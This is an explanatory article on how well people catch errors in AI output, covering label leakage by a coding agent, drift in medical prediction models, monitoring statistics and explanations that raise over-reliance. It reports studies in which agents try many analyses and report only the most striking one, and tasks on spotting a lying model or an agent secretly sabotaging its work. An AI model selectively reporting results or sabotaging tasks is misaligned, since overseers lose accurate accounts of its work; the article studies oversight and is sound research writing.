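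Participants also improved during the session. They saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they repaired rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They did extra checks in about 92% of tasks in the first half and 91% in the second, but more of the later checks exposed the defect. Participants also recognised an exposed defect more often, in 19 of 20 tasks in the second half compared with 11 of 15 in the first. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Practice and suspicion may both have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

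### A model that predicts its own labels

A silent defect in code produces a wrong result for some input, but a data analysis can reach a worthless conclusion even when every number is calculated correctly. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave a task that carried this risk to 20 professionals at a large technology company (five each of designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists). They had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicted which employees would leave a company, using an AI agent in a code editor.

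The dataset included information such as the hours each employee spent in meetings but, as noted in the instructions, not who had left. Participants therefore had to invent a substitute for the missing column (the label) and work out what they could conclude from a model trained on it. When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it invented a label from some of the data and then used the same data to predict that label. This is called label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the model's inputs.

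Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees left, and evening work had nothing to do with it. The agent, however, labels everyone who works more than ten hours a week in the evenings as having left. It then trains a model to predict who left, with evening hours among the inputs. The model only has to learn the ten-hour rule, so it can match the agent's labels for all 1,000 employees.

| Evening work per week | Employees | Invented label | Model's prediction | Really left |
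|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 hours | 200 | Left | Left | 20 |
| 10 hours or less | 800 | Stayed | Stayed | 80 |

The model is 100% accurate against the invented labels and 74% accurate against what really happened. It was right about 20 of the people it expected to leave and 720 of those it expected to stay. Predicting that nobody would leave would have been right 90% of the time. The model flags 20% of the people who left and 20% of those who stayed, so its sensitivity, d′, is zero.

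Engineers normally test a model on data kept back from training, to check that it has not just memorised its examples. That test does not help here, because the agent would have used the ten-hour rule to label the test data as well, and the model would pass. A better approach is to build the label from a later week and predict it from earlier weeks. The model then has to forecast something, although it is still a stand-in for resignation.

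### Why experts missed it too

Fifteen participants, nine novices and six experts, got as far as training a model. Seven of the novices' models (78%) and four of the experts' (67%) had label leakage, and none of these 11 participants noticed. The difference between the groups means very little because they are so small that one fewer novice with leakage would have made the two rates equal.

Ma and colleagues classed participants as experts based on self-reported experience and confidence in seven data-science skills, so the eight experts included two product managers and a software engineer. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided leakage, and both were data scientists with at least five years in the role. The two novices whose models had no leakage showed no awareness of the problem, so they apparently avoided it by luck.

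To detect the leakage, people had to compare the part of a long notebook that created the label with the part that listed the model's inputs. Someone who did not know what the inputs were could not see that they overlapped with the label. When the researchers asked afterwards, four of seven experts could explain which inputs their model used, but only one of ten novices could. The only visible clue was an accuracy of 90% or more, which seems good to anyone who does not know how hard it is to predict resignations.

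Experts could lose their advantage by delegating too much. One experienced data scientist handed the whole job to three subordinate agents, chose not to look at their intermediate work, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Three of the eight experts scored zero on the questions about their own work. Others worked through the data step by step and challenged the agent's choices, but they finished much less. Participants who understood their work well completed 30% of the required notebook on average, compared with 76% for those who understood it poorly, and two designers who completed all of it could not answer any of the questions.

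Asking the agent to check its own work did not solve the problem either. One participant had agents criticise each other, and another asked whether the prototype met all the requirements, but both ended up with complete notebooks that contained the leakage. Checking against a list of requirements would not reveal it, because a leaky model has inputs, outputs and an accuracy figure like any other.

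As in the programming experiment, people's confidence was a poor guide to the quality of the work. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in the finished notebook (ρ = 0.68, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly), but their notebooks were not measurably better.

The half-hour limit surely made more people miss the leakage, since the company had given job applicants several days for the same task. The agent also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model might avoid the mistake or warn about it. The share of people who missed it is therefore specific to this experiment.

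### Comparing claims with evidence

Participants then spent another half hour without AI, editing a plan and criticising a finished notebook from a different analysis. That analysis examined whether employees who made more use of an AI assistant spent more or less time in meetings and on email. The researchers had planted eight flaws in the notebook. A reader could find five of them from the written description of the method. For example, the analysis removed everyone who never used the assistant, which makes it impossible to calculate what share of employees had adopted it. Finding the other three required comparing a claim with the code or results behind it.

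Fourteen of the 20 participants noticed that non-users had been removed. Three noticed that a chart's axis made three nearly identical values look very different. None noticed that the text described a data-cleaning step that the code did not perform, or that the notebook never stated its main result. The correlations were about −0.005, which means practically no relationship, but the text explained only what a high or a negative correlation would have meant.

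Participants had two chances to catch the five flaws in the text, which appeared in both the plan and the notebook. Counting only the notebook, they still caught those flaws 28% of the time, compared with 5% for the other three. A quarter of the participants were data scientists, who must have known what a correlation of −0.005 means, so they probably read the explanation without looking back at the number.

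The exercise may have encouraged this, because participants had to write their criticism as a prompt for the agent's next attempt, which invites suggestions for improvement more than line-by-line checks. The researchers also counted only the planted flaws that people caught, so these figures are hit rates and don't show how often people raised false alarms.

### When every step is defensible

Some of the planted flaws were debatable. One was that the analysis measured adoption by how many days people used the assistant and ignored how much they did with it. Many competent analysts would accept that as a first attempt. Answering a question with data often involves dozens of such choices, and different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

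In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents received the same data, hypothesis and definition of the quantity to estimate, but disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. This was true even among analyses that passed a compliance check. The differences came from choices such as which other variables to account for and whether to combine data from different years.

A checker who receives only one of these analyses may find nothing wrong with it, however expert they are, because the problem could lie in the analyses that the agent ran and did not report. Suppose there is no real effect, and an agent tries 20 defensible analyses, each with a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the true chance would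 be lower, but an agent that reports only the most striking result can still mislead without making a technical mistake.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, argue that this selection among analyses is often a bigger problem than flawed analysis. They gave agents personas with different beliefs and found that the agents' conclusions tended to match those beliefs. In one test, on an immigration dataset that 42 human research teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of human teams with different ideologies. So human researchers already had this problem, but agents make it easier to try many analyses. Miao and colleagues propose using this ease to have agents run and record many plausible analyses of the same data, so that nobody has to judge a result in isolation.

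### Errors caught along the way

Someone who supervises the work as it happens can see evidence that a finished report leaves out. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept a complete record of a scientist working with a team of AI agents at a powerful X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. In three experiments, which took more than 50 hours of active work, the scientist and agents mapped how tiny particles had arranged themselves in two samples. One agent operated the instrument, another analysed the measurements, and a third chose where to measure next.

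The researchers then used AI to search every message for corrections, meaning messages showing that an earlier claim or action had been wrong. For each correction, they traced the original mistake, where someone first caught it, and who reported the fix. Human annotators checked samples of the results. Depending on the experiment, 59% to 68% of corrections involved more than one participant.

This suggests that catching an error in a long piece of work often takes more than one participant. One can notice that a result looks odd, and another can find the line of code that caused it. A single reviewer of finished work has to do both. But the participants included the agents, so the percentages do not show how much the human contributed. They also cover only errors that somebody corrected, so they cannot show what share of all errors was caught.

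A full record can also help people who check the work after it is finished. Luo and colleagues, cited by Luthra and colleagues, studied AI systems that write scientific papers. They found that many failures were hard to detect from the finished paper, and that auditing was much more effective with the code and a full record of the work. For label leakage, the code that created the label is the essential evidence, and someone who sees only the accuracy figure has almost no way to detect the problem.

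### Subject knowledge or programming skill

Anthropic's analysis seems to contradict the finding that better programmers catch more faults. However, the company used Claude to infer people's occupations and rate their expertise in the task at hand, not their ability to code. In one of its examples, an accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert because they can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notice when it mishandles an unusual case.

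Expertise, by that definition, made much more difference to success than occupation did. Sessions with novices ended in what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions from the same month that involved similar kinds of work of similar value. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Among all sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

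However, Anthropic's measure cannot show who is good at catching silent failures, because a successful session can still contain undetected faults. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was some firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's confirmation. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the 43 programs with unrepaired silent defects had all passed their checks, and most of their users were confident in them. Many would probably have counted as verified successes, unless Claude had spotted the defect that the user missed.

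The expertise ratings have a problem similar to label leakage. Claude rated each user's expertise partly on what they asked it to verify and on whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, then used the same transcript to judge whether the session succeeded. Users who catch the agent's mistakes will therefore tend to be rated as experts and to have successful sessions, whatever they knew beforehand. Comparing similar sessions does not remove this overlap. Passing tests and saved changes do not depend on Claude's opinion of the user, so the link between expertise and success is not entirely circular, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

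The occupation result does not have the same overlap, and people outside software did surprisingly well. They may have chosen easier programs, though, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code or found faults in it.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if subject knowledge and programming skill help at different points. In the gym experiment, everyone received a written description of what the program should do. This reduced the advantage a gym manager would have had, so differences in programming skill could matter more. In ordinary work, the rule that a refund has to cancel a charge may not be written down, and the person who knows it may be an accountant rather than a programmer.

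Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) think, as they write in *From More to Better*, that statistical, computational and domain knowledge all help people recognise errors in an agent's analysis, and that hands-on experience with AI tools helps them understand how the tools fail. This is professional opinion, drawn from a discussion among researchers and practitioners who run experiments at companies such as Netflix, Spotify and Microsoft. The programming experiment does not support the part about experience with tools. Chou and colleagues also worry that AI will take over the routine tasks from which junior analysts learn when a result might be misleading.

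Someone who could not read Python could have found all six silent defects in the gym programs if they had tried the right input and known what the answer should be. For example, a gym manager could enter two back-to-back classes and see them turn into one. But a personnel manager could try the employee model on any number of employees without exposing the leakage, because the data contained no record of who had really left. To find the fault, they would have to know how the agent had made the labels and why that mattered.

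## Noticing that a system has got worse

Someone with enough knowledge could find the label leakage in the employee model by studying one notebook, but nobody can find a decline in accuracy that way. Any one of the system's mistakes could have happened before the decline, and only the rate of errors has changed.

### Why systems decline

A model stays accurate only while the world roughly resembles its training data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) says that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because populations age, treatments improve and hospitals change how they measure and record things.

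Inputs can also shift without any obvious change in the patients. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to pick out chronically ill patients who may soon need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. The model apparently gave that test little weight, so the shift did no great harm, but a similar change in a more important input could have distorted the risk scores.

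Faulty equipment and software errors do similar damage. A worn microphone in a digital stethoscope could muffle heart murmurs, and a broken database query could fill a column with zeros. A software error is not strictly drift, because nothing around the system has changed, but someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell the difference.

People who work case by case rarely see enough to notice a pattern of failures. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 people involved with medical AI. One imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women, where one nurse sees a failure, another nurse sees one months later, and each thinks of it as a one-off. Another interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months. The staff found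 out only because a researcher using the data said it made no sense.

### Doctors with a failing assistant

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice a decline while it is happening. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

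Half of the participants saw the machine's advice before they answered. The others had to answer before they saw it, and could then revise their answers. Requiring people to commit to their own judgment first is a form of cognitive forcing.

Participants' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The cognitive-forcing group answered once before seeing the advice, and these first answers did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings cannot explain the fall. Cognitive forcing did not help overall, and in the last block this group did worse (52%) than the group that saw the advice first (65%).

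Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned the decline unprompted. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed it becoming less reliable. The second figure may be too high, because some people might have said yes anyway, and no group used a system that stayed reliable for comparison.

Participants were not told the right answers, so they could not count the AI's errors, but they could have counted how often they disagreed with it. The last column below assumes a doctor who judges 80% of the recordings correctly, whether or not the AI is right.

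| Block | AI correct | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal | Expected disagreements in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 8.0 |

The rise from 2.6 to 4.4 is easy to miss. Eight disagreements in ten should be noticeable, since a doctor this accurate would almost never disagree so often with a system that was right 90% of the time. But a disagreement can also mean that the doctor is wrong, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants drew this conclusion. In the cognitive-forcing group, confidence in their own first answers had fallen by the third block, while trust in the AI fell detectably only by the fourth. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

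Neither work experience nor self-rated skill with a stethoscope made a measurable difference, but the evidence for this is limited because the study included few experienced doctors and only about a tenth of the participants worked in cardiology. The decline was also much faster than most real ones and always followed the same order, and participants had no patient in front of them. A slower decline on a busy ward would probably be harder to notice. Because the pictures in the last block were mismatched, the researchers cannot tell how much of the final drop came from the bad advice.

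The doctors did stop some errors. In the last three blocks they were more accurate than the AI, although less accurate than doctors working without it. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers are better placed than treating doctors to detect malfunctions, because they can track results across many patients.

### Correcting cases without finding the fault

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better with a faulty system. They decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

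For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, which made the scores shown to workers too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to the end of 2017. Workers sent for investigation 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

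The investigations suggest the workers had good reasons. Social workers who visited the families opened cases for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

The workers had evidence unaffected by the fault. They heard the call and could open the family's records, where the missing history was still recorded correctly. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment had only a recording and a few details about the patient.

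This does not show that the workers knew a score was wrong. Someone who ignored the score and judged each case from the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. The workers did not ignore it altogether, since their decisions moved closer to the scores after the model was introduced, but they could correct a case by giving other evidence more weight. Some mismatches were also not errors at the time. For example, the county might have identified a different person as the perpetrator after the call.

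In 2022 the county confirmed to the Associated Press, for *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, that the fault had produced some wrong scores for more than two years. A worker's decision to override a score didn't count as a fault report. It would also have been poor evidence of a fault, since the score covers only part of what matters and a worker may reasonably override a correct score because of something the caller said. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which call screeners considered the tool unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, but they had received very little information about how it worked.

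An engineer who knew nothing about child welfare could have found the fault by recalculating a sample of old scores from the records and comparing them with the scores on the workers' screens, much as the researchers did later. This check needs no information about what happened to the children, so it could have begun in the first week.

The workers' corrections may also become rarer as staff change. A 2022 follow-up, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than the decisions of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived.

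### How many cases it takes

Suppose a hospital does learn the right answer to every case. It could look at ten cases at a time and raise an alarm if the system got four or more wrong. If each case has the same independent chance p of an error, the probability of an alarm is:

P(4 or more errors) = 1 − Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 3

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten cases are wrong. For a system that is 90% accurate, p is 0.1 and the probability of a false alarm is 1.3%. If accuracy has fallen to 60%, the probability of an alarm is 62%. In the heart-sound experiment, the alarm would have gone off in the second block, which contained exactly four errors.

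Smaller declines take far more data. The number of verified cases needed to detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁ is roughly:

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constant 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, which checks only for a decline, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline. The required sample size, n, is about 250 for a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% and about 950 for a fall from 90% to 87.5%.

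Only cases that can reveal the fault help to show that a system has got worse. Suppose the share of cancers that a hospital's mammography software finds has dropped from 90% to 85%. To detect the drop, the hospital needs results from about 250 women with cancer. At five cancers per 1,000 women screened, that means about 50,000 mammograms.

Repeating the test causes another problem. A hospital that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, deal with this by setting a stricter limit. The hospital plots the error rate each month and investigates if it rises above:

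p₀ + 3√(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

With a normal error rate of 10% and 100 verified cases a month, the alarm limit is an error rate of 19%. A system whose error rate is still 10% exceeds the limit in about one month in 500. But a system whose error rate has risen to 15% exceeds it in only about 11% of months, so the alarm takes nine months on average to go off.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is quicker because it keeps a running total of small excesses:

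Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 12.5)

Here xₜ is the number of errors among the 100 cases in month t, and 12.5 is halfway between the 10 errors expected from a healthy system and the 15 expected after the decline. While the system is healthy, S keeps returning to zero. After the decline, it grows by about 2.5 a month. An alarm set to go off when S exceeds 10 detects the decline after four or five months on average, and false alarms are about as rare as on the simpler chart.

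An overall error rate can also hide a severe problem in a small group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for 5% of patients and stays the same for everyone else, overall accuracy falls only to 88.5%. Detecting that drop would take about 2,600 verified cases. Someone who checks the group separately needs only 13 verified cases from it, or about 260 patients in all if the hospital verifies everyone. But that person has to think of the right group first, and testing many groups requires stricter limits to keep false alarms from multiplying.

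### When the right answers are missing or misleading

Hospitals often learn the right answer (the "ground truth") months after the software gives its output, or never. A patient whose scan the software wrongly cleared may go to another hospital when symptoms appear. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, counts 15 sources that report missing ground truth as a problem and only eight that address it. Nine sources report measuring drift (change in the data) as a problem, and 18 address it. Engineers seem to have more methods for noticing that the data have changed than for finding out whether the outputs have got worse.

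Clalit's blood test illustrates the difference. A change in an input may be harmless, and a harmful change may not show in the inputs, for example if a new treatment alters what a given test result means for a patient. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of accuracy. Ordinary variation also sets off alarms. One person interviewed by Owens and colleagues said that predictions "always" drift, partly because people get more done on Mondays than on Fridays.

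Another check is to rerun the system on a fixed set of cases with known answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends this for AI systems that judge the output of other medical AI. If the results change, the software has changed. But old cases cannot show whether the system still works for today's patients, so the paper recommends that clinicians also review new cases.

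Even complete records can mislead, because doctors act on a model's warnings. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that a successful model can appear to be failing. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 10 of the patients without an alert. Doctors treat the 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. In the records, only 10% of the alerts appear correct, when 40% were. The model's hit rate, the share of deteriorating patients it flagged, appears to be 10 out of 20, or 50%, when it is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

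The correction for the share of alerts that are right is:

true share = observed share − CE / P(A)

CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration, here −30/1,000 or −0.03, and P(A) is the share of patients with an alert, here 0.1. This gives 0.10 + 0.03/0.1 = 0.40. CE is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. An analyst has to account for everything that influences both who gets treatment and who deteriorates, which takes medical knowledge as well as statistics. Hospitals could instead withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify once the model is part of normal care.

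### A model that few hospitals had tested

To recognise a decline, a hospital needs to know how well the system originally worked there. Many hospitals did not know this about a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis,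 a hit rate of 33%, and raised alerts in 18% of all stays, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Those rates give a sensitivity, d′, of only about 0.5.

The model had not necessarily got worse. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had partly learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Finding this out required knowledge of how hospitals bill for sepsis and how doctors treat it, as well as the skill to run the analysis. Ward staff could see that most alerts were false, but they had no alerts to check for the 1,709 patients the model missed.

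The second version of Epic's sepsis model is considerably better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits at four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could work badly. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when the researchers counted each visit once and 0.72 when they counted every prediction made during it. If an analyst compared a per-visit AUC from last year with a per-prediction AUC from this year, a model that hadn't changed would appear to have got worse.

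The alerts could also have made the model look better in this test than it was, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. The effect was probably small, since sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived. In August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the original version.

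### Who could do the monitoring

Some hospitals have built tools for this work, such as Clalit's input checks. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes Stanford's software for running models inside its medical records, which includes modules that track accuracy over time. Its developers tested 12 models "silently", meaning that the models made predictions before any doctor relied on them, so the predictions could first be compared with outcomes.

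Such arrangements still seem unusual. Owens and colleagues found no well-established monitoring programme among the people they interviewed, though nearly all of them knew that models decline. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study of a possible shared service for radiology, describes current monitoring as mostly manual and reactive, with hospitals relying on user complaints and occasional audits. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after release.

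Noticing that a system has got worse mainly requires statistical expertise, along with enough machine-learning expertise to know what might have changed. In most organisations, data analysts and engineers are the most likely to have this expertise. Domain experts supply the right answers and must judge whether a change matters to patients. People familiar with the system can help explain an alarm because they may know, for example, that the laboratory changed its equipment the week before.

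An organization can employ these people and still have no one doing the monitoring. A machine-learning researcher told Owens and colleagues that monitoring was not their role and that hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed to take it on. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch everything to taking every football player except the goalkeeper off the field. Another interviewee said that junior engineers tended to leave for better-paid jobs once they had learned the system.

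Gaube and colleagues propose that senior clinicians and safety teams meet weekly or monthly to review signals such as alert rates, clusters of overrides and IT complaints. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* adds that hospitals should decide in advance on two or three conditions that trigger a review, and name a standing group to act on them. In Allegheny County, a group like this might have noticed that workers kept overriding low scores for families with long histories, and asked an engineer to look at the inputs.

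A small hospital may not be able to detect a modest decline even with the right staff. If it can verify only 20 cases a month, it will need about a year to collect 250. Hospitals that pooled their results would find a fault in a product they all use much sooner, but pooling could hide a fault caused by a new scanner at a single site.

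## Whether explanations and AI assistants can replace expertise

A small hospital may have nobody who can diagnose a mole from a photograph, let alone track a model's accuracy from month to month. It might hope to buy software to supply the missing expertise. If the software that assessed the mole also displayed its reasons, a nurse could perhaps judge whether they were good. An AI assistant could help the nurse work through the case, or a second AI system could check the assessment without the nurse.

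### What explanations display

Explanations of a model's output on an image mostly take one of three forms. A heat map colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. A set of similar examples shows comparable images with known diagnoses. A plain-language explanation, which a language model usually writes, lists reasons such as an irregular border.

An explanation of a model's prediction can expose a mistake. Suppose a model has learned that moles photographed next to a ruler are usually cancerous, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that has nothing to do with the disease. A heat map showing which parts of the photograph most influenced the model would be brightest on the ruler, and almost anyone would see the fault. But if the model relies on an irrelevant shade of brown within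 the mole, the heat map will be brightest on the mole, just as it would be for a sound model. Only someone who could diagnose the mole without the model would notice the error.

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, which is useful only when the system and the diagnoses are right. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reported a gain in accuracy too. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) summarize research outside dermatology in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They write that confidence figures, highlighted features and written reasons often fail to help people decide when to rely on a model, and can make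 over-reliance worse.

### Persuasive reasons for a wrong diagnosis

The largest test so far appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes an experiment with 623 people who had no medical background. Each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without advice from an AI model, which was right about ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's prediction and confidence alone, or to see a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images.

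Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the advice. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind.

| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

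The kinds of advice that helped most when the AI was right also did the most damage when it was wrong. Explanations apparently made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when to follow it. The overall gain from written explanations exists because the AI was right five times out of six:

(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) ≈ 7.7

If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points. This is only a rough estimate, because people would probably have become more suspicious of such a poor system. The differences between the kinds of explanation are also uncertain. Written explanations did significantly more harm than a bare prediction when the AI was wrong (p = 0.035), but the researchers found no significant difference in overall accuracy.

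The written explanations rarely described features that were absent from the photograph. In one case, the model had labelled an odd-looking but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves had different shapes. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign for melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. A dermatologist would know this, but a lay person had no reason to suspect it. GPT-4V wrote its reasons after the model had made its prediction, so it could produce plausible support for a wrong answer as well as a right one. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

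### How resilient the doctors were

Xu, Hu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph, from more than 30 conditions, with up to three guesses. Without AI, their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy.

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, told Zewe that clinicians check the AI against their own diagnosis, which non-experts don't have. His explanation would also fit the experiments with radiologists.

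However, the physicians' numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Their accuracy was 11.5%, so it could not fall by more than 11.5 percentage points, while the lay participants' accuracy could fall much further. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a rare rash anyway, accepting a different wrong answer from the AI does not lower their measured accuracy.

The researchers also gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians, which allows a fairer comparison. They classed participants as deferential if they never correctly diagnosed a photograph that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But this measure also counts as deferential people who reject the AI's wrong answers and then name other wrong diseases, so it partly measures ignorance of skin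 disease.

Explanations did not improve the physicians' accuracy more than a bare prediction did. Accuracy rose by about 26 points with a bare prediction and about 18 with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Written explanations did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 without AI.

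*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, concludes that doctors' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The share of physicians who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's written explanation before making their own diagnosis. But the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, with only about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four physicians. Final accuracy was about the same whether physicians saw the explanation before or after making their own diagnosis, and making doctors answer first did not help them in the heart-sound experiment either.

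### Assistants that leave accuracy flat and errors in place

Besides justifying an answer, an AI assistant can offer alternatives or break a question into parts, which might let people who know little about a subject check work they could not judge alone.

Shi and colleagues tested this with 416 people recruited online, who gave 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions. The questions included whether a robot's plan was dangerous, whether a language model was lying and whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer. Some people had no help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from the language model Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. In a third condition, Google's Gemini divided questions into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

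People got 62.5% of the questions right without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with divided questions. Overall accuracy was therefore almost the same with and without assistance, but a difference appears when we separate the questions the AI got right on its own from those it got wrong. The table does this for candidate answers, scaled to 1,000 questions.

| | Questions | People right without help | People right with candidate answers |
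|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| AI wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With candidate answers, people got 48 more questions right where the AI was already right, and 56 fewer where it was wrong. If their job is to catch the AI's errors, the 56 lost answers are a serious failure that the 48 gained do nothing to offset. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would see a fall of less than one point. Dividing the questions had a similar effect. It raised overall accuracy by two points but reduced the number of AI errors that people could have corrected from about 132 to 80 per 1,000.

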